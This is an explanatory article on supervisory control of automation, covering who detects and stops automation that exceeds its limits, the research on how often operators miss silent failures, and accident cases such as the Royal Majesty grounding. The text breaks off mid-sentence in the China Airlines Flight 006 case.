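# Who detects and stops automation that exceeds its limits: the human operator or the machine

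## What does supervising an automated system involve?

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard, defines automation roughly as a device or system doing by itself a job that a person used to do. Autopilots, factory robots and cars that steer themselves along a motorway all fit this definition. Few such systems run without a person in charge. That person, the operator, usually sets the goal, watches the machine work towards it and steps in when something needs changing. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this supervisory control. The operator may be a pilot, a driver, a nurse or someone using software at a desk.

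Every automated system has limits, set by the conditions its designers built it to work in or the scope someone authorised it to act in. When it exceeds them, the operator or the machine has to detect the problem, and one of them has to stop the behaviour. Designers can leave detection to the operator, who ends the automation's behaviour after seeing a problem (an operator-detected stop), or they can build the automation to detect when it reaches a limit, signal this, and then hand over or halt (a machine-detected stop). To compare the two, it helps to know what the operator's job involves.

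### Where the idea came from

Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, came to supervisory control through spacecraft. A command to a distant spacecraft can take minutes to hours to arrive, so steering it from the ground in real time is very hard. According to Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, Sheridan's solution was to divide the intelligence between the people on the ground and the computer on board. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, addressed the same problem under water, where an operator controls a remote vehicle and its arms and sensors, and a computer can take over more or less of the work.

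By 1983 the subject of supervisory control had grown enough for the US National Research Council to bring nine experts together for two days. The resulting report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), applies the term to aircraft, ships, power plants, chemical works and factory robots. The term comes from an analogy with a workplace supervisor, who gives staff general directions. The staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. How closely the supervisor has to follow the work depends on how capable the staff are.

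Sheridan and Hennessy use "supervisory control" in a strict and a loose sense. Strictly, the computer closes a control loop by itself: it reads its sensors, acts, reads the sensors again and corrects, with only a blanket authorisation from the operator. Loosely, the term also covers a computer that condenses data for display, or expands a short command into detailed movements, without any feedback of its own. The operator sees and acts through the computer in both cases, and so may not know which kind of system it is. This seems important for stopping, because an operator who does not know whether the computer checks its own results does not know whether it will correct a mistake or continue with it.

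They also assume that nobody can keep track of everything in a complex, semi-autonomous system. Their ideal design would show the operator only the information needed for a decision, in the clearest form, suggest what to do, and alert the operator to conditions such as failures. The advice to have the machine do some of the work of detecting problems is therefore at least four decades old.

### The five tasks

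Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five tasks: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. For example, a driver may have a car with lane keeping, in which a camera finds the painted lines and a motor steers between them. She plans when she picks a route and decides whether lane keeping suits it. She instructs the system by switching it on. She monitors by watching the road and the car's position, and she intervenes by taking the wheel when the car does something she doesn't want. If the car wanders at a particular junction, she learns to switch lane keeping off there.

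These tasks repeat over different timescales. The operator monitors the system and makes small adjustments at very short intervals. After intervening, the operator gives the system new instructions, which takes longer. What the operator learns informs planning over an even longer period.

Noticing a problem is part of monitoring, and ending it is part of intervening. Operators can fail at either task, by missing a problem or by being slow to act once they notice it. The five-task scheme assigns both tasks to the person by default. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) describes leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions as the "classic" approach.

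Sheridan and Hennessy point out that systems differ greatly in which tasks fall mainly to the person and which to the computer. In their example, a nuclear power plant, the division depends on the severity of the problem. For extreme abnormalities, electronic circuits trigger the emergency systems, such as the high-pressure injection of coolant, and the operators then follow up. The operators manage less threatening failures from start to finish.

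### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan thought that laypeople wrongly treat automation as all or nothing. In 1978, he and Verplank proposed a list of ten levels that includes the stages in between. The wording varies slightly between versions. The list below paraphrases the version that Hawley and colleagues adapted from Sheridan's 1992 book.

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
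2. The computer lays out all the possible actions.
3. It cuts them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, and otherwise acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
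10. It does everything and takes no account of the person.

Level 5 is management by consent, in which the automation acts only after the operator approves. Level 6 is the clearest case of management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator intervenes. If the operator is inattentive, the work stops under management by consent but goes ahead under management by exception. From level 7 upwards, the operator may still be able to intervene, but only after the action has started.

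Military systems provide examples of both. Hawley and colleagues, who wrote for the US Army, call it totally unacceptable for a computer to launch nuclear missiles without human consent. The Patriot air defence system, however, was managed by exception in both Gulf wars, engaging ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it. It succeeded against the missiles but also made what they consider an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, which they trace to misclassified tracks. When a system misclassifies a friendly aircraft, its own data show no error that it could report to the operator.

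Consent is no complete protection either. Approval comes before the action, and the automation may reach its limit halfway through carrying it out.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added a second dimension by dividing the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A navigation app gathers and analyses traffic data by itself, recommends a route, and leaves the driving to the person.

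Both schemes are useful for describing who does the work, but neither covers noticing that the work should stop. Two cars with lane keeping that steer without asking the driver are at the same level and automate the same stages, even if only one of them checks how well its camera can make out the lane lines and sounds a chime when it can't. The other steers on whatever the camera returns. This is probably the most important difference between the two cars for somebody deciding whether to look away from the road.

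Self-checking could be treated as another function with four stages of its own: the machine gathers data about its own performance, analyses them, selects a halt and carries it out. This works if the designer thinks of it. Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to consider how reliable the automation is, what a failure would cost, and complacency, which means checking automation less often than its real failure rate warrants. But these considerations are for deciding how much to automate, not who should catch a failure. Sheridan gets closer to that question by distinguishing sharing control, where person and computer handle different parts of a job at the same time, from trading control, where one takes over from the other. He says the main issue in trading is when control should go to the computer and when it should come back, which still requires someone or something to notice that the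 time has come.

The levels have drawn criticism on other grounds too. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a frustrating gap between the predictions and what happens in practice. Shneiderman (2020) objects to the single scale, on which more automation has to mean less human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should aim high on both. A car that steers itself well and has an off switch that always works would presumably rate high on both, but the switch would help the driver only if she noticed that she needed it.

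### Who notices and who ends it

Treating the two jobs separately gives four combinations, all of them familiar from daily life.

| | A person ends it | The machine ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A person notices | A lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses the door-open button. | Someone spots a red sock in the white wash and presses cancel; the washing machine stops the drum, drains and unlocks the door. |
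| The machine notices | The engine-temperature lamp comes on, and the driver pulls over and switches off. | A kettle with no water in it cuts its own power. |

Sheridan and Hennessy give the lift operator as the simplest case of supervisory control. The washing machine is the least clear-cut of the four examples, because every stop button relies on some machinery. It belongs in the machine's column because the person only requests the stop, and the machine then runs the sequence that takes the drum from spinning to safely open. The top row contains the cases where the operator detects the need to stop. In the bottom row, the engine lamp is an example of a handover and the kettle is an example of a halt.

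A failure or exceeded limit is a silent failure if the automation does not signal it, and an alerted failure if it does. A human or machine detector can make two kinds of error. A miss is a real problem that goes unreported, such as an engine that overheats while the warning lamp stays dark. A false alarm is a report of a problem that does not exist, such as a lamp that lights up when the engine is cool. When the machine misses a problem, the failure is silent and only the operator is left to detect it. False alarms do harm more slowly, by making the operator distrust the system. Sheridan and Hennessy include whether warning indicators deserve trust among the things an operator has to judge. An operator who distrusts a system may spend a lot of extra time checking its low-level functions.

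### A car whose lane markings vanish

Suppose the driver with lane keeping is doing 100 km/h when she reaches a resurfaced stretch of road that has no lines yet. Suppose first that the car gives no warning. The camera can't detect the lane, so the steering motor either holds its last angle or stops applying force. If the car's heading is off by half a degree, it drifts sideways by about a quarter of a metre every second. A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so it starts to leave the lane after about three and a half seconds. In that time the driver, without help from the car, has to notice the drift, understand that the system is no longer correcting it, and steer.

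If the car also checks its own camera, the software continuously estimates how clearly it can detect the lane lines. When the estimate drops below a threshold, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the operator must resume control. If the camera can detect that the lines end 60 metres ahead, the chime sounds a little over two seconds before the car gets there, giving the driver that time in addition to the time the car takes to drift. She still has to stop the automation, but when the check works, she no longer has to discover the problem from the car's behaviour.

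A handover requires a driver who is ready to take over. If she does not respond, some designs have the car slow down and stop by itself. This helps only if the car can reach a safe state, meaning a condition it can enter and remain in without causing harm. A car stopped off the road is in a safe state, but a car stopped in the fast lane hardly is, and lane keeping that merely switches itself off at 100 km/h has not reached one at all.

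### What a machine can be expected to announce

The missing lines are a fairly easy case because a designer can anticipate them. How much a machine can report depends on the kind of problem.

A malfunction occurs when a part stops working as built. Some malfunctions are easy to detect. If the camera's cable comes loose, the signal disappears, and a simple self-test will catch that. A camera knocked slightly to one side is harder to catch because it still sends sharp, plausible pictures. Automation can also hide a malfunction by compensating for it. If a tyre slowly loses air and pulls the car to the right, the lane keeping system steers left, and the car stays in the middle of the lane until the motor reaches its limit. Hawley and colleagues report that Bainbridge warned about this pattern in process control, where automation compensates for a drift towards failure, so the drift becomes visible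 only when it is too late to correct. She wanted automatic systems to signal such drift unambiguously. She also argued against building machines that get worse gradually, which engineers usually consider a good quality, because gradual decline makes failure harder to spot.

When an automated system reaches a known design limit, all its parts still work as built, but it is operating in conditions its designers ruled out, such as missing lane lines, heavy snow, or a bend too tight for the steering motor. Because the designers know these conditions, they can write a check for each one. The difficulty is measuring the condition accurately enough to avoid both misses and false alarms.

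An automated system can also have limits that nobody foresaw. Suppose a road crew has blacked out the old lines and painted new ones, and in low evening sun the blacked-out paint shines brighter than the fresh white. The camera picks up the old lines clearly, and the car follows them towards the barrier. The car's estimate of how clearly it can see the lines stays high, so the check from the earlier example passes. Hawley and colleagues point out that when operators train in simulators, nobody can simulate a fault that nobody knows of, and even a predictable fault may unfold in unknown ways if it has never happened before. The same should apply to writing checks. Unless the machine has some general way to flag unfamiliar conditions, it will give no warning when it reaches an unforeseen limit, and the driver will have to catch the failure by looking at the road.

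Similarly, software can check only those limits on its authority that someone has specified. Purchasing software with a spending cap can compare each order with the cap and reject any that exceed it. If its owner also expects it not to buy from a competitor but never wrote that down, the software has no rule to check such an order against.

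## How often do people notice when automation fails?

When automation fails silently, only the operator can notice. In experiments, operators have caught from about a third to nearly all of these failures. The share depends heavily on their other tasks and on how the automation behaved beforehand, so no single percentage would mean much.

Research on the problem began with jobs that involved hardly any automation. In the Second World War, British radar operators missed more signals of enemy submarines after about half an hour on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, which he described in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948). People watched a pointer step round a blank clock face once a second and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. The double jumps were easy to see for someone paying attention,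 but in a two-hour session people missed more of them after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

An operator who supervises a machine has a somewhat different job from Mackworth's volunteers. The machine handles most events correctly, so the operator needs to catch only its mistakes, usually while doing other work.

### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty volunteers worked on a PC flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they had three tasks at once. They kept a marker on a target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions without any signal, and the volunteers had to catch those themselves.

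The researchers varied the routine's reliability, which was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For one group of volunteers it stayed at 88%, so the routine missed about one malfunction in eight. For a second group it stayed at 56%. For a third group it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

Volunteers caught 33% of the malfunctions that an automated routine missed when its detection rate was constant, and 82% when the rate varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes and apparently arose because changes in the error rate kept people checking. The average detection rate can't explain it, because a routine that spends half its time at 88% and half at 56% averages 72%, which lies between the two constant rates. Seeing many errors doesn't seem to be enough to keep people checking, since the constant group included people whose routine missed more than 40% of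 the malfunctions.

In a second experiment, similar participants had no task except monitoring. They detected nearly all the malfunctions, whether the routine's reliability was constant or varied. The malfunctions missed in the experiment that produced the 33% figure were therefore clearly visible, but people had other tasks to do at the same time.

Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection, describes later work by Parasuraman and others with the same kind of set-up. People who monitored the engine themselves, alongside the other two tasks, detected 70% of the malfunctions. When they supervised an automated routine that did the monitoring, they detected fewer than 40% of its failures. Pilots did better than other volunteers but still caught fewer than 60%.

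A supervisor's detection rate covers only the malfunctions that the automation misses, so it can't be compared directly with the rate for people working alone. If a routine catches 88% of malfunctions and its supervisor catches a third of the rest, together they catch about 92%, well above the 70% that people catch alone. If the routine catches only 56%, the total is about 71%, and the automation adds almost nothing. These figures are only a rough guide because they combine numbers from different experiments. Poor supervision of good automation can still leave the whole system better off on average, but the malfunctions that both person and machine miss may well be the ones that do the most damage.

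An earlier experiment had found no such effect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) gave people a simulated air traffic control task, either with or without an automated aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, and people who had relied on it detected the conflicts about as well as people without it. The most likely explanation for the different results is that these people only had to watch the radar screen, and Parasuraman and colleagues' volunteers also did well when monitoring was their only task. But with only two failures per person, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It is therefore fairly weak evidence that automation does no harm to monitoring, though it is better evidence that the harm isn't inevitable.

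### How realistic are the failure rates?

Nearly all of this work is open to the objection that its results may not apply to a system that fails once a year. Laboratory automation has to fail often because researchers have only an hour or two with each volunteer and need enough failures to count. No airline would buy an autopilot that misses one malfunction in eight, let alone more than four in ten.

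In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session, during either the first or the last ten minutes. When people had several tasks to do at once, only about half of them caught the failure, and they were more likely to catch it early in the session than late. The same decline appeared when their only task was simple monitoring, but when their only task was complex monitoring, they detected the failure equally well in both periods.

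So people also monitor a machine poorly when it doesn't fail often enough for them to get used to it. Even a single-failure experiment is very different from real life, though, because the volunteers had first used the system that day and, like most people in experiments, were waiting for something to happen. The percentages are also much less precise than in an experiment with dozens of failures per person, because each volunteer contributes only one yes-or-no result.

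Gawron notes that detection in vigilance tasks improves when signals are frequent, and reports an experiment in which people detected fewer automation failures the more reliable the automation was. Both findings suggest that volunteers, who see failures at artificial rates, miss fewer of them than operators of real, very reliable systems would. But a volunteer loses nothing by missing a simulated engine fault, and a real fault may come with noise, vibration and a warning from a colleague. It is hard to know which of these effects is stronger. The percentages from any one laboratory probably don't transfer to a cockpit or a control room. Comparisons within an experiment (one task against three, or early against late) seem more likely to hold, because both sides have the same artificial features.

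### Pilots and autopilots

In some of the older flight simulator experiments that Gawron reviews, pilots' ability to notice a failure depended heavily on what it looked like. In 1968, Vreuls and colleagues made autopilots fail in different ways during the final approach to landing. In one kind of failure, the autopilot went dead and stopped correcting the aircraft's path. In another, it slowly pushed the aircraft off course, at a quarter of a degree per second. Pilots missed 39 of the 216 dead autopilots (18%) but only 5 of the 216 slow pushes (about 2%). Without a caution light, they took nearly 16 seconds on average to detect a dead autopilot and about 7 seconds to detect a push. They missed fewer failures when they had a caution light.

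Eighteen per cent is a high miss rate for people on final approach, when an undetected autopilot failure could be fatal. An autopilot that stops working is similar to the driver's lane keeping in the earlier example, which stopped applying force. In both cases, nothing moves suddenly, and the vehicle continues more or less as before for a while.

Two experiments from the 1990s found that pilots can take a long time to respond to slow failures. Beringer and Harris tested 24 pilots with 290 to 10,000 flight hours. When the autopilot rolled the aircraft rapidly to one side, at 12 to 15 degrees per second, the pilots responded within 1 to 5 seconds. When the attitude indicator, the instrument that displays whether the aircraft is level, slowly drifted from the correct reading, the fastest pilot took about 13 seconds to respond and the slowest took more than four minutes. In an earlier experiment,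 Beringer gave 29 pilots a slow pitch failure, which tilted the nose by only a fifth of a degree per second, and they took 21 to 85 seconds to respond. Averaging such results into one detection rate would hide the difference between fast and slow failures.

The older studies disagree about whether people notice failures better when they are steering or when they are watching. Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots make simulated landings with no visibility. Sometimes the autopilot controlled the aircraft, sometimes the pilot did, and sometimes they divided the work, with the pilot controlling either the sideways or the up-and-down movement. The pilots missed some failures in directions they were controlling by hand, but none in directions the autopilot was controlling.

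Kessel and Wickens found the opposite in a series of experiments over about five years. Volunteers either tracked a moving target on a screen by hand or watched an automatic system track it, and had to report when the behaviour of the controls changed. Those who were steering noticed sooner and more accurately than those who were watching.

To reconcile these results, Rouse (1981) suggested that steering helps people notice a failure if it gives them cues, such as a control that no longer has its usual effect, and leaves them enough attention to use those cues. Otherwise, steering only adds work. Landing an aircraft blind in gusty wind, for example, takes much more attention than following a dot on a screen. Gawron finds this explanation plausible but describes the research as sparse and contradictory, which seems right. This evidence is too weak to support the claim that people always monitor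 worse than they control.

### Drivers who only have to watch

Automated driving raises this question for ordinary drivers as well as trained professionals. In a 1999 Dutch experiment, twenty people drove a simulated car on an automated highway, where cars control their own speed and can follow each other closely. At one point the automation malfunctioned, and the gap to the car ahead would shrink to ten centimetres unless the driver took over. Half of the drivers did not respond at all, according to de Waard's talk on automated driving, *Automatisch rijden*.

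Ten of the twenty drivers did not respond, but with so small a sample, the true figure for drivers in general could reasonably be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The ten also may not have all failed to notice the problem. Drivers gave this condition the highest risk rating in the experiment, which suggests that at least some saw what was happening and left it to the car. In either case the driver did not stop the automation, but a brighter display wouldn't help someone who has seen the problem and trusts the car to handle it.

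In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) looked for the vigilance decrement in a simulated partially automated car. The car steered and kept its speed for 40 minutes while the driver watched for roadside hazards that it could not detect. As the drive went on, drivers noticed fewer hazards and responded more slowly to the ones they did notice. By the end they detected 30% fewer than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). The drivers found the work demanding and stressful.

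The procedure affects how much weight the numbers deserve. In a follow-up experiment that closely matched the original, 60 students travelled at 60 miles per hour along a straight, foggy road. A car waited at every junction. About one in nineteen stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and the student had to press a button for those. The rest had stopped at a safe distance. Each car was visible for about a third of a second. At the faster of two rates, a car appeared every two seconds, which comes to 1,200 cars in 40 minutes, 64 of them dangerous.

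The task resembles Mackworth's clock far more than motorway driving. Real drivers would usually have much longer than a third of a second to look, but they also meet far fewer than 64 hazards in 40 minutes. Vigilance research suggests that such frequent hazards should have made the task easier.

In the follow-up, drivers detected significantly more hazards in the first ten minutes than in any later period, and detection did not clearly decline after that. The drop in detection ranged from 6%, when cars appeared at the slower rate and on a predictable side of the road, to 20%, when they appeared at the faster rate and on an unpredictable side, but the experiment was too small to establish that this difference was real.

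False alarms fell as well, and pressing the button less often lowers both hits and false alarms even if a person's eyesight and attention haven't changed. Researchers therefore distinguish sensitivity, or how well a person can tell a real problem from a harmless event, from caution, or how much evidence the person wants before reporting a problem. In the follow-up, the drivers became both more cautious and less sensitive. They may have become more cautious partly because hazards were about twice as common in the practice drive, so they began by expecting too many, but that would not explain the loss of sensitivity.

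### Does more automation make failures worse?

How much of the work is automated, known as the degree of automation (DOA), could also affect how well people cope when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) argue that it does in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They compare automation to trees, which fall harder the taller they are. With a higher degree of automation, people and machines together should perform better while the automation works and worse when it fails.

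Three of the four had tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Because the experiments measured different things, such as the time taken to find a fault or the accuracy of decisions, the researchers converted the results to rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, and again from worst to best performance. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, a statistic based on comparing every pair of conditions. Tau is +1 if the more automated condition had the better performance in every pair, −1 if it had the worse performance in every pair, and 0 if there is no tendency either way.

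The average was +0.51 for routine performance, based on 16 experiments, and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down, based on nine. Chance would not easily explain either difference from zero. The average for situation awareness, roughly how well people knew what the system was doing, was −0.29, so awareness tended to be lower with more automated systems.

A tau of −0.34 does not measure how much worse people did, so it does not mean that performance fell by 34%. The researchers counted conditions that did not differ significantly as tied, so they treated a large but noisy difference the same as no difference at all. "Performance after failure" meant how well people did the task by hand once the automation had gone. That includes remembering what to do as well as noticing the failure, so the result bears only partly on detection.

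Across the four stages of automation, the trade-off became much sharper when designs went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this step, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after failure. This suggests that a nurse would cope better with the failure of a system that only identifies what is probably wrong with a patient than with the failure of one that also picks the treatment. However, the individual results suggest that only two of the six experiments contributed to the −0.90, so it is best treated as a promising lead.

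The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning objected to this, having already doubted whether such models describe real operators. In 2019 they published data from a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant. Professional control room crews tested the plant's pressure relief system with a computerised procedure system, working either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. During the tests, a valve would fail to close. Crews with more automation dealt with this no worse than crews with less, and on one measure their situation awareness was better. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the tree model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

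Wickens and colleagues raise several objections in their reply. The most serious is that a valve in the plant stuck, while the computerised procedures, the automation being studied, kept working. There is no reason to expect working automation to make people worse at handling a broken valve, and it might well help. To test the model, the procedure system itself would have had to disappear or suggest a wrong step. They also point out that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not reveal a trade-off between routine performance and the handling of failures.

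They also criticize the study's measurements. The situation awareness test assessed whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a real difference. Operators also reported feeling further out of the loop with more automation, as predicted, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because it did not show up in performance.

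The objection about the valve seems decisive for the narrow question of what happens when automation fails. The automation in the nuclear study never failed, so the study is not evidence that professionals cope well when it does. But the meta-analysis didn't measure control room crews, and Wickens and colleagues accept the complaint about students. They conclude that whether the effect holds in complex real workplaces is still open.

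### When the highlighting fails

A 2025 air traffic control experiment casts doubt on the idea of a simple scale from less to more automation. In a simulation, 192 people watched for aircraft on course to come too close to each other. Some had automation that highlighted conflicts and near misses, and resolved the conflicts by hand. Others had automation that resolved the conflicts itself. The rest had both. The automation failed once in every case.

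People who had only the highlighting were the most likely to miss a failure. Their miss rate was 42 percentage points higher than that of people who had only the resolving automation. They appear to have let the highlighting direct their attention, so they did not look closely at a conflict it left unmarked. Under the tree model, a failure of the resolving automation should instead be the most dangerous, because that automation does more of the work.

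For people who had both kinds of automation, the results depended on which part failed. When only the resolving part failed, they noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people without highlighting, and their miss rate was 8 points lower. When both parts failed together, their miss rate was 15 points higher. The 8-point improvement is modest, amounting to about four people out of 48 if the four groups were the same size. The 42-point deterioration is much harder to dismiss.

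Whether people detect a failure may depend less on how much of the work a machine does than on whether it tells them where to look. The highlighting is a machine detector that, when it works, helps people catch the failures of other automation. When it silently misses something, people are less likely to notice it than if they had never had the highlighting. This doesn't contradict the meta-analysis outright, because that mostly measured how well people took over a task, not whether they spotted one missed event. But it suggests that less automated systems aren't necessarily easier to supervise.

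### When automation gets slightly worse

In all these experiments the automation failed at a definite moment. Automation can also become slightly less accurate without making any single mistake that proves it. For example, the error rate of a model that inspects products might rise from 10% to 15%. The operator already expects some errors, and has to work out from the errors alone that they have become more frequent.

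*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed how much worse an aid must get before people report it. The data came from an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to check smartphone screens for scratches. Each person worked through 12 scenarios. A scenario began with a training phase, usually 60 inspections, in which the person learned whether the aid was 75% or 90% reliable. In the next 100 inspections, the aid's reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each of the aid's verdicts and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become permanently worse.

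The researchers fitted a curve that gives the probability, p, that a person has pressed the button by a given point. For a loss of reliability of L percentage points, the equation is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × L

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a report. The number a sets how readily people report a failure when nothing has changed, and b sets how quickly reports increase as the loss grows. After all 100 inspections, a was −2.359 and b was 0.514 for an aid that began at 90%, while a was −0.788 and b was 0.312 for an aid that began at 75%.

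For a 5-point loss in an aid that began at 90%, the right side of the equation is −2.359 + 0.514 × 5, or about 0.21, which corresponds to a probability of 55%. The same calculation gives the following values for the other cases.

| Loss of reliability | Reported a failure, aid began at 90% | Reported a failure, aid began at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 31% |
| 5 points | 55% | 68% |
| 10 points | 94% | 91% |

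Some of the 68% in the middle row who report the loss are probably right by luck, because 31% of people with this mediocre aid would have reported a failure even if nothing had happened. The difference between their 68% and the 55% for a good aid therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people supervise a mediocre aid better.

A 5-point loss multiplied the odds of a report by about 13 with the 90% aid and by slightly less than 5 with the 75% aid. So people were better at distinguishing a real decline from no decline when the aid had started out good, but they also wanted more evidence before reporting one. At a loss of 5 points, this caution outweighed their greater sensitivity, and they reported the decline less often than people with the 75% aid. At 10 points, the two groups reported it at nearly the same rate.

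Arithmetic probably explains part of the difference in sensitivity. When a 90% reliable aid loses 5 percentage points, its errors rise by half, from about 10 in 100 to 15. When a 75% reliable aid loses 5 points, its errors rise by only a fifth, from 25 to 30, and the number of errors in any 100 inspections already varies more by chance. The second change would be harder to detect even for a computer that simply counted errors. The caution has more to do with human psychology. Tan and colleagues think that a good record leads people to expect reliability, and so to treat the first extra errors as bad luck.

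Reports also became much more common with time. By the same model, only about 14% of people had reported even a 10-point loss after 20 inspections, whichever aid they had. After 40 inspections, about half had. An operator who eventually catches the decline may already have accepted many bad verdicts.

These percentages describe a typical participant, but participants varied widely. Somebody one standard deviation more reluctant to report than average would have a 16% chance of reporting the 5-point loss in the 90% aid, while somebody one standard deviation less reluctant would have an 89% chance. An employer therefore can't predict from the 55% figure what one particular worker will do. The conditions also made the loss easier to notice, because participants knew that the aid might get worse, had just spent an hour or less learning what normal looked like, and checked every verdict. A busy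 inspector who had used the aid for a year would probably have none of these advantages.

When real declines are rare, cautious reporting is useful because it produces fewer false alarms. Suppose an aid loses 5 points of reliability in one run out of twenty and is otherwise unchanged. About a quarter of the typical operator's failure reports would be correct with the 90% aid, but only about a tenth with the 75% aid, even though the operator with the 75% aid catches more of the real declines. Someone who has to stop a production line after every report might reasonably prefer the more cautious operator, despite the extra missed declines.

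## Why do people miss failures they are there to catch?

In the flight simulation experiments, volunteers with other tasks to do missed many malfunctions that were in plain sight.

Accident investigations help explain why people miss failures because each one reconstructs a single case almost minute by minute. They can't show how often this happens, since nobody investigates the voyages on which an officer spotted and fixed the fault. But they reveal several different ways of missing a failure, and each needs a different remedy.

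### Attention goes to the work that needs it

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute missed failures to how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks can't attend fully to all of them. A manual task soon goes wrong if neglected, but an automated one usually carries on, so the operator pays more attention to the manual work. Each time nothing fails, the habit grows stronger. Parasuraman and Manzey found this effect in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. They also found that people can miss a failure while looking straight at the right display, because they don't take in what is on it.

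Pilots' reports also suggest that attention is the main problem. Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019) describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary reports from US flight crews and others. Failure to monitor was the main problem, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate category and came up less often. This ranking is only suggestive, because pilots may find it easier to admit that they were busy than that they trusted a machine too much.

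The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes a case in which people looked but did not notice a failure in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The cruise ship left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About an hour later, the cable to its satellite navigation (GPS) antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and compass heading. As a result, this ship's autopilot stopped correcting for wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm. From then on, its small screen displayed SOL (no valid satellite position) and DR (dead reckoning).

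The autopilot steered by these estimates until 10.25 the following evening, when the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles west of its intended track. Nobody had noticed the problem for about 33 hours (the NTSB says more than 34, roughly the length of the whole voyage). The ship had drifted sideways at an average of only half a nautical mile an hour.

The officers did look at the receiver during that time. The captain required them to plot the ship's position on a chart every hour, and they copied the coordinates from the screen that displayed SOL and DR. All of them testified that they hadn't seen the letters during their watches, although they knew what the letters meant. The crew noticed the letters immediately after the grounding. Bainbridge had written twelve years earlier that making operators keep a log is a classic way to hold their attention, but that people can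 write down numbers without noticing what they are.

This case is better evidence of looking without seeing than of competing tasks. The sea was calm, visibility was at least ten miles, and nobody on the bridge seems to have been overloaded. But the officers had come to rely on an autopilot alarm to tell them about GPS trouble. The autopilot continuously calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Earlier GPS dropouts had usually set it off. On this voyage, the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed data, so the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound. The NTSB calls this reliance on the alarm a primary/backup inversion, Wiener and Curry's term for people ceasing to check the main indicator and waiting for the backup alarm instead.

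On the last evening, the officers had several more chances to notice the error. The chief officer detected a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west, and glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights that aren't usually visible from the traffic lanes, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer took no action. A shallow-water alarm might have alerted him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero metres. Throughout, the electronic map on the console showed the ship on its planned track.

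### Automation that compensates until it can't

A control system cancels out disturbances, so it can keep everything looking normal while a disturbance grows. The earlier example of the leaking tyre illustrated this problem. Bainbridge warned of it two years before an accident that closely fits the warning.

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board, was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. The greater thrust on the left tended to turn and roll the aircraft right. The pilots could have corrected this with the rudder, but the autopilot could only turn the control wheel left, which moves control surfaces on the wings. The flight recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP, N4522V, 300 Nautical Miles Northwest of San Francisco* (1986) show how the autopilot used up the control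 it had.

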